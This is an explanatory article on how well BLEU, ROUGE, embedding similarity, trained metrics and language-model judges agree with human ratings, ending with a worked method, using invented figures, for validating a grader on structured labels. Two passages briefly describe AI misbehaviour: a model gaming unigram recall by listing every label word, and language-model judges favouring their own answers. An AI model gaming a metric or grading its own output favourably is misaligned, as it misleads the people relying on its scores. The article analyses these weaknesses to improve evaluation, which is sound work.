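Papineni and colleagues compared BLEU scores with human ratings for five sources of English translations of Chinese news. The average ratings of the five sources correlated with their BLEU scores at 0.99 for native English-speaking raters and 0.96 for native Chinese-speaking raters. The sources were three commercial programs, a human translator who was a native speaker of neither language, and a native English speaker. Ten native English speakers and ten native Chinese speakers living in the United States, none of them professional translators, rated each source's translations of 50 sentences from 1 to 5. The sentences were drawn at random from the 500 in the test set.

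The English speakers judged only readability and fluency, so the higher figure does not measure whether the translations were correct. The Chinese speakers' ratings of the two human translators did not differ significantly, although the translators' BLEU scores were 0.19 and 0.26.

Each correlation also rests on only five points, three programs and two humans. The programs had BLEU scores of 0.05, 0.08 and 0.09, well below those of the humans. A made-up score that gives 0 to every program and 1 to every human would correlate with these BLEU scores at 0.95, although it doesn't distinguish between the programs. Any score that separates humans from programs will correlate well on such a test.

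Averaging hides an automatic score's errors on single items. Suppose human ratings vary within each system with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the systems' true averages differ with a standard deviation of 0.5. Suppose also that the automatic score equals the human rating plus a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. On single items, the score and the rating correlate at 0.49. When both are averaged over 500 items per system, the random errors nearly cancel, and the correlation is 0.98.

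BLEU varies considerably between small groups of sentences. IBM researchers split their test set into 20 blocks of 25 sentences and computed BLEU for each block. The two best programs averaged 0.081 and 0.090, with standard deviations of 0.025 and 0.020, so the difference between their averages was less than half of either standard deviation. The researchers could still tell the programs apart because both had translated the same blocks.

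### Two early counterexamples

Turian, Shen and Melamed tested BLEU on shorter texts in *Evaluation of Machine Translation and its Evaluation* (2003). They used six machine translations of 728 Arabic sentences and ten machine translations of 878 Chinese sentences. Judges had rated the translations for fluency and for how much of the meaning they conveyed. For each length from 1 to 50 sentences, the researchers built 1,000 documents from randomly chosen sentences and checked how well each score ranked the systems on each document.

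The human ratings were a poor standard for judging automatic scores. The two judges who agreed least had rated the same 227 sentences for meaning, and the rank correlation between their ratings was 0.019, which is practically none. Turian and colleagues concluded that when judges disagree with each other, a mismatch between their ratings and an automatic score does not show that the score is bad.

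On the Chinese data, the F1 score on single words ranked the systems more accurately than BLEU. BLEU gives extra credit for longer matches, and many of these were stock phrases such as "of the" and "Xinhua News Agency". Extra references made BLEU worse on the longer Arabic documents, because they contained more n-grams that a poor translation could match by chance.

In 2006, Callison-Burch and colleagues reported a case where BLEU ranked whole systems very differently from human judges. In a 2005 contest run by NIST, the Arabic-to-English entry that people ranked first came sixth by BLEU. R² is the share of the variation in human ratings that a straight line through the BLEU scores explains. Across all seven entries, it was 0.14 for meaning and 0.002 for fluency. Without the entry that people ranked first, it rose to 0.87 and 0.74.

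English speakers had helped produce that entry by choosing among machine-made phrases and editing the result. The other six entries were all statistical systems trained on the same texts, and most had been tuned to raise BLEU. In one sentence from the contest, the reference reads that an Iranian official "would boycott the conference", and the edited entry has "will not attend". The edited version matched 24 single words and was rated 5 and 4 for meaning. A rival matched 27 but left out the boycott, and was rated 3 and 2.

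Callison-Burch and colleagues then ran their own test with Systran, a rule-based translation program. They trained one statistical system on so little data that its BLEU score was only just above Systran's, and a second on the full data. Three judges rated each system's translations of 300 French sentences. Systran's ratings were far better than expected from its BLEU score. The researchers recommend BLEU for tracking small changes to one system or comparing systems of the same kind, and advise against it for comparing systems that work in different ways.

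People who grade labels often compare a model fine-tuned on past tickets with a general model, which is the comparison they advise against. The fine-tuned model copies the label format, while the general model may write a sentence, so a string score measures the difference in style as well as the difference in accuracy.

### Which parts of BLEU help

Song, Cohn and Specia (2013), in *BLEU Deconstructed*, changed BLEU one component at a time and measured the effect. Their sentence-level test used 10,278 pairs of translations between English and Spanish, French or German, taken from the translation contests of 2009 to 2011. They kept only pairs that at least two people had judged and on which at least 60 percent of the judges agreed. They used Kendall's tau to measure how well the scores agreed with the human judgements.

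For whole systems, they used the 2008 contest. They ranked the systems by each score and by human judgement, then averaged Spearman's correlation between the two rankings over six language directions.

| Version of the score | Tau, single sentences | Rank correlation, whole systems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard BLEU (smoothed for sentences) | 0.212 | 0.796 |
| Without clipping | 0.210 | 0.796 |
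| Arithmetic instead of geometric mean | 0.229 | 0.801 |
| Single words and 2-grams only | 0.230 | 0.799 |
| Recall, arithmetic mean, no brevity penalty | 0.246 | 0.793 |
| Recall of single words only | 0.273 | not reported |

Clipping made almost no difference, probably because real systems rarely repeat a word many times. The brevity penalty helped standard BLEU, whose tau fell to 0.188 without it. The penalty harmed recall-based scores because recall already penalises omissions.

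The simplest score, the share of the reference's words that occur in the translation, did best on single sentences. It agreed with the judges on about 64 percent of pairs, compared with 61 percent for standard BLEU. Both figures are modest for pairs on which the judges mostly agreed with each other, and they are in line with the tau values of 0.165 to 0.236 that Chen and Cherry found when they compared smoothing methods.

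On whole systems, the versions in the table are nearly equal, with the recall-based one slightly behind BLEU. Someone who tested only system averages would conclude that these design choices don't matter.

Single-word recall also does better than BLEU on the ticket labels. For "category billing priority high", the correct nine-word sentence gets 1, the answer with the wrong priority gets 0.75, and the answer with both fields wrong gets 0.5. But a model could easily exploit this metric by outputting every word of every label, since "category billing refund shipping priority high low" also gets 1. Translation systems in the contests had no reason to do that, so the problem couldn't show up in the experiment.

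### Averaging or pooling

BLEU's inventors pooled the n-gram counts of a whole test set, which gives long sentences more weight. Cavalin, Domingues and Pinhanez (2025), in *Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics Correlates Stronger with Human Judgements*, argue that averaging sentence scores is better. They found that only ten of the 345 recent translation papers they looked at stated which method they had used.

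They tested both methods on data from the 2023 metrics contest at the Conference on Machine Translation. Experts had scored translations for three language pairs on several dimensions of quality, and raters had given direct scores for eight pairs. The table shows the average correlation between each automatic score and the human scores for whole systems. BLEURT and COMET are neural networks trained to score text, and chrF compares short runs of characters.

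| Score | Expert scores | Direct ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BLEU, pooled | 0.425 | −0.006 |
| BLEU, averaged over sentences | 0.776 | 0.729 |
| chrF, pooled | 0.392 | 0.285 |
| chrF, averaged over sentences | 0.806 | 0.802 |
| BERTScore | 0.855 | 0.821 |
| BLEURT | 0.872 | 0.917 |
| COMET | 0.923 | 0.926 |

Another result from Cavalin and colleagues casts doubt on their pooled figures, and so on the apparently enormous gain from averaging. They drew 1,000 random resamples of each test set, computed pooled BLEU on each and averaged the results. This applies the same formula to the same sentences, so it should give nearly the same score as ordinary pooling. In the IBM data, for example, the average over blocks of 25 sentences is within 0.003 of the pooled score for all five sources. In Cavalin and colleagues' data, the resampled and ordinary scores correlate at only 0.53, with means of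 0.43 and 0.29 respectively.

They also report that pooled BLEU on a full test set is about as unreliable as on a single sentence, which they see as a weakness of pooling. A programming error that scored only the first sentence of each set would produce both results. Averaging may still be the better method, but 0.425 probably understates how well pooled BLEU agrees with human judgement. This doubt doesn't affect the other rows, where the trained networks lead and the averaged string scores come fairly close to BERTScore.

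### Tests on language-model answers

Translations are long, and most of the evidence above predates language models. Three recent studies tested string scores on answers that language models wrote.

#### Warranty claims

The warranty study by Mo and colleagues comes closest to grading labels, because the models wrote each repair in a fixed format. People rated how well each predicted repair matched the recorded one on a six-level scale from 0 (no match) to 1 (perfect match), where 0.8 meant minor omissions or rewording. The researchers computed nine automatic scores and measured how closely each reproduced the human ranking.

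| Score | Spearman | Kendall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Similarity of sentence vectors | 0.733 | 0.607 |
| Language model as judge | 0.724 | 0.678 |
| BLEURT | 0.703 | 0.566 |
| Word overlap weighted by rarity (TF-IDF) | 0.683 | 0.564 |
| BERTScore | 0.676 | 0.537 |
| Edit similarity | 0.655 | 0.526 |
| Single-word precision | 0.579 | 0.495 |
| Sentence BLEU | 0.579 | 0.467 |
| 2-gram precision | 0.530 | 0.438 |

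Edit similarity did better than BLEU and both n-gram precisions. The gap between edit similarity and the best score is fairly small, at 0.08 on Spearman's correlation. BLEU didn't improve on single-word precision, which is one of its components. Weighted word overlap beat BERTScore without needing a neural network. It gives less weight to words that occur in many texts, so it would discount template words such as "category" and "priority".

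The judge, GPT-4o-mini, used the same six-level scale as the human raters. This may help explain why it leads on Kendall's tau, since scores with the same few levels order answers similarly.

#### Questions about plants

In *Beyond BLEU* (2025), Nainia, Vignes-Lebbe and colleagues fine-tuned language models to answer questions about French botanical descriptions. A biodiversity expert rated 100 answers from 1 to 5 on five qualities. Correlations with the expert's accuracy ratings were 0.22 for BLEU, 0.29 for ROUGE-L and 0.32 for BERTScore. Exact match was nearly uninformative.

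One question asks for the colour of the hairs under a plant's leaflets. The reference answer is "The hairs are white." The model answered that the underside is covered with fairly dense, semi-erect white hairs. The expert gave this answer 5 for accuracy, but its BLEU score was 1.7 out of 100.

The low correlations are partly a result of the sample. The expert's average accuracy rating was 4.74, so most answers must have received the top mark, and there was little variation for any score to predict. The study used only one expert, so it also can't measure how much two experts would disagree. Nainia and colleagues warn that high scores can hide factual errors, but in all three of their worked examples, the expert rated the answer fully accurate and the scores were too low.

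#### Long answers

Xian, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering*, collected answers from seven language models to three kinds of questions and had people rate 2,079 of the answers for correctness and informativeness. They tested ROUGE-L, which is close to edit similarity, but not BLEU or edit distance. They computed rank correlations with the human ratings separately for each model, and the table gives the lowest and highest of the seven.

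| Questions | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | GPT-4o as judge, detailed instructions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facts from Wikipedia | 0.44 to 0.75 | 0.45 to 0.75 | 0.34 to 0.60 |
| Ambiguous factual questions | −0.02 to 0.53 | 0.03 to 0.34 | 0.23 to 0.72 |
| Open questions from Yahoo! Answers | −0.14 to 0.29 | −0.10 to 0.26 | 0.55 to 0.84 |

The string score was at least as good as the language model on the Wikipedia questions but almost useless on the open questions. A factual question has one right answer and few ways to phrase it, so overlap with the reference is informative, whereas an open question has many good answers and a single reference covers only one.

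On the ambiguous questions, a form of exact match that looks only for the short correct answers agreed with people better than ROUGE-L did for six of the seven models. This suggests that searching an answer for the expected values is a sound approach for labels too.

ROUGE-L and BERTScore fell as answers got longer, and Xian and colleagues also found that the length of the reference affected the string scores.

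#### No consistent winner

*The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025) reviews two decades of studies comparing automatic scores with human judgement and finds that their results often contradict one another. In one study of news summaries, single-word ROUGE was the weakest version of the score, but in a later study on different data it was the strongest. The review also reports that automatic scores are better at spotting bad systems than at ranking good ones, and that they correlate more strongly with human judgement for whole systems than for single answers.

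The review includes a 2023 study by Liguori and colleagues that is especially relevant to structured output. They tested scores on computer-generated attack code, and exact match and edit distance agreed best with human evaluation. BLEU and ROUGE with 4-grams failed to measure whether the code was correct. One wrong token can spoil code, as it can a label, so it makes sense that the strict scores did well.

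### What can replace string scores

#### Sentence vectors

A neural network can turn a text into a list of numbers, called an *embedding* or vector, such that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A program then compares two vectors u and v by the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

Cosine similarity multiplies two vectors number by number, adds the products, and divides the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths. For the vectors (4, 3) and (3, 4), this gives (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Vectors used in practice have hundreds of numbers. Mo and colleagues used the model all-mpnet-base-v2 for the best-ranked score in their table.

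Vectors help with synonyms, such as "high blood pressure" for "hypertension", which every string score rates as a poor match. They handle opposites badly because the networks learn from the contexts in which words occur, and "high" and "low" occur in much the same contexts. Oliva and colleagues note that a sentence and its negation can get similar vectors, and that the result depends on which network a researcher chooses. For a field whose allowed values are "high" and "low", exact match is safer and takes less compute.

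#### Trained metrics

BLEURT and COMET are neural networks that learn from human ratings of text. They did best in the 2023 translation data, and Cavalin and colleagues report that such networks also beat BLEU consistently in the 2022 contest. Their training covers roughly a hundred of the world's 7,000 or so languages, and they can fail on subjects missing from it. Some versions of COMET also read the source text, so they need a source in a language the network was trained on.

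A network trained to rate translated sentences probably had no support ticket labels in its training data. On the warranty claims, BLEURT's Spearman correlation with human judgement was only 0.05 higher than edit similarity's.

#### Language models as judges

A judge given a marking scheme along with the answer and the reference can accept "urgent" for "high" if the two are equivalent under the scheme. In the tests above, this was the only method that worked on open questions.

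The grade depends on how the judge is set up. Xian and colleagues found that short instructions produced more high grades than long ones, and that detailed instructions brought GPT-4o closer to the human ratings for six of the seven models on the ambiguous questions. They also varied the judge's *temperature*, which controls how random its output is. On the Wikipedia questions, GPT-4o's answers ranked fourth among ten models at a temperature of 0, sixth at 0.3 and second at 0.7. The models' grades were close together, so small changes were enough to reorder them.

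Judges also favour their own answers. Gemini 2.0 beat GPT-4o in 26 percent of comparisons when GPT-4o was the judge and in 47 percent when Gemini was. Claude 3.5 beat GPT-4o in 66 percent of comparisons when GPT-4o was the judge, 59 percent when Gemini was and 81 percent when Claude was. The order of the three models was the same under every judge, so Xian and colleagues recommend relying on rankings more than on grades, and using several methods.

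Judges also give long answers an advantage. According to the paper's introduction, they have no significant length bias, but its results and conclusion report one. On the open questions, grades rose with length more steeply than human ratings did, and the judges seldom gave a long answer a low grade. ROUGE-L has the opposite bias, so a team that replaces it with a judge may see a wordy model's score rise even though its answers are no better.

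Oliva and colleagues add that judges are slower and more expensive than other scores, and that they agree more with ordinary raters than with experts. The weaker agreement with experts matters when a label needs professional knowledge, such as a diagnosis.

A judge can also be too strict. Mo and colleagues read 81 of 1,500 test cases that their judge had scored below 0.8, and found that many of the answers were correct but worded differently or given at a different level of detail. They read only low-scoring cases, so this check doesn't show how many wrong repairs the judge passed.

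For labels with allowed values, a judge is therefore most useful for answers that a program can't parse and for fields that hold free text. A program can score the rest by comparing each field exactly, which avoids these biases.

### Testing a score on one's own labels

The correlations above range from below 0 to above 0.9, depending on the task, the models and the raters. A team therefore has to test a score on its own labels, and a few hundred hand-marked answers are enough to start.

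#### Marking a sample

The team draws answers at random from every model it wants to compare. Two people mark each answer right or wrong without seeing any score, then settle their disagreements. If they disagree often, the marking instructions need improving before the team tests any score, as the judges in Turian and colleagues' data show.

The sample needs enough wrong answers to estimate how often a score counts them as right. If 95 percent of the answers are right, a sample of 200 will include only about ten wrong ones, which is too few for a good estimate. The team can then mark more answers from the weaker models, and report results for right and wrong answers separately.

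#### Measuring agreement

If people have marked each prediction right or wrong, a simple way to measure agreement is to pair every right prediction with every wrong one and find the share of pairs in which the right one scores higher. Ties count as half. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a score that ranks every right prediction above every wrong one gives 1.

The six ticket answers from the discussion of structured labels are a small example. Three are fully right (the exact match, the paraphrase and the full sentence) and three are not (one wrong field, both fields wrong and a missing field). Pairing each fully right answer with each of the others gives nine pairs.

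- Single-word precision orders 2.5 of the 9 pairs correctly, or 0.28.
- Edit similarity and sentence BLEU each order 4 correctly, or 0.44.
- Exact match gets 6, or 0.67, thanks to ties.
- Searching the answer for allowed values gets 8, or 0.89.

These answers illustrate known weaknesses, so the figures don't estimate how well the scores would do on real tickets. The string scores would do better on a random sample, because it would contain many more exact matches and ordinary mistakes.

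#### Choosing a threshold

To use a score to decide whether an answer is right, the team needs a threshold above which answers count as right. All the numbers in the rest of this section are invented. Suppose a model extracts diagnoses from medical notes, and the team has marked 200 answers, 140 right and 60 wrong. The table shows the results at different thresholds for edit similarity.

| Accept if edit similarity is at least | Right answers accepted (of 140) | Wrong answers accepted (of 60) | Verdicts that match the marks | J |
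| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (accept everything) | 140 | 60 | 70% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 126 | 36 | 75% | 0.30 |
| 0.7 | 119 | 24 | 77.5% | 0.45 |
| 0.9 | 105 | 9 | 78% | 0.60 |
| 1 (exact match) | 77 | 0 | 68.5% | 0.55 |

Accepting every answer already gets 70 percent of verdicts to match, so the share of matching verdicts is a poor guide. The last column is Youden's J, the share of right answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted. It is 0 for a grader that accepts everything or nothing, and 1 for a perfect one. A cut-off of 0.9 gives 105/140 − 9/60 = 0.60, the highest J in the table. Mo and colleagues also used J to set their cut-off for high-quality output, at 0.77.

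J weights the two kinds of error equally. In a hospital, accepting a wrong diagnosis may be much worse than rejecting a correct one, and the team might then prefer exact match. The nine wrong answers accepted at 0.9 could include "type 1 diabetes" for "type 2 diabetes", which differ by one character in 15 and score 0.93.

#### Checking on fresh answers

A threshold chosen on a sample partly fits chance features of that sample. The team therefore fixes its thresholds, then applies them to marked answers from outside the sample. Suppose there are 100 of these answers, 70 right and 30 wrong.

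| Score and threshold | J on the first 200 | Right accepted, fresh (of 70) | Wrong accepted, fresh (of 30) | J on the fresh 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Edit similarity, 0.9 | 0.60 | 52 | 5 | 0.58 |
| Sentence vectors, 0.83 | 0.60 | 60 | 14 | 0.39 |
| Language model as judge, 4 out of 5 | 0.80 | 66 | 5 | 0.78 |

Edit similarity and sentence vectors looked equally good on the first sample, but the vectors' J fell by a third on fresh answers. The team might have tried dozens of cut-offs for the vectors and picked the one that happened to work best on the first sample. The judge still does best, though 30 wrong answers are too few to measure precisely how often it accepts a wrong answer. It accepted 5 of them, or 17 percent, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 34 percent.

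The team can also save money by sending the judge only the answers that exact match doesn't accept. Exact match accepted 77 of the first 200 answers without a mistake, which leaves 123 for the judge.

#### Correcting the pass rate

Once the team knows both acceptance rates, it can correct the judge's results on a large unmarked set. Let a be the share of right answers that the grader accepts, b the share of wrong answers that it accepts, and P the share of all answers that it accepts. The true accuracy is then approximately

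accuracy = (P − b) / (a − b)

On the fresh answers, a is 66/70 = 0.94 and b is 5/30 = 0.17. If the judge passes 60 percent of a new batch, the estimated accuracy is 56 percent.

The formula works only if a and b are accurate for the model being graded, and with string scores they usually aren't. Suppose two models are each right on 80 percent of notes. One writes bare diagnoses, and edit similarity with a threshold of 0.9 accepts 90 percent of its right answers. The other writes full sentences, and the same grader accepts 20 percent of its right answers. If the grader also accepts 15 percent of each model's wrong answers, it accepts 75 percent of the first model's answers overall and 19 percent of the second's.

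Calculating acceptance rates separately for each model reveals the problem, but the formula can't fully correct it. For the second model, a − b is only 0.05, so an error of one percentage point in the pass rate moves the estimated accuracy by 20 points. The team would have to extract the diagnosis from each sentence and score only that, or use another grader for that model. The team also needs new marks whenever the model, its instructions or the label format changes, since any of these can change how right answers are worded.
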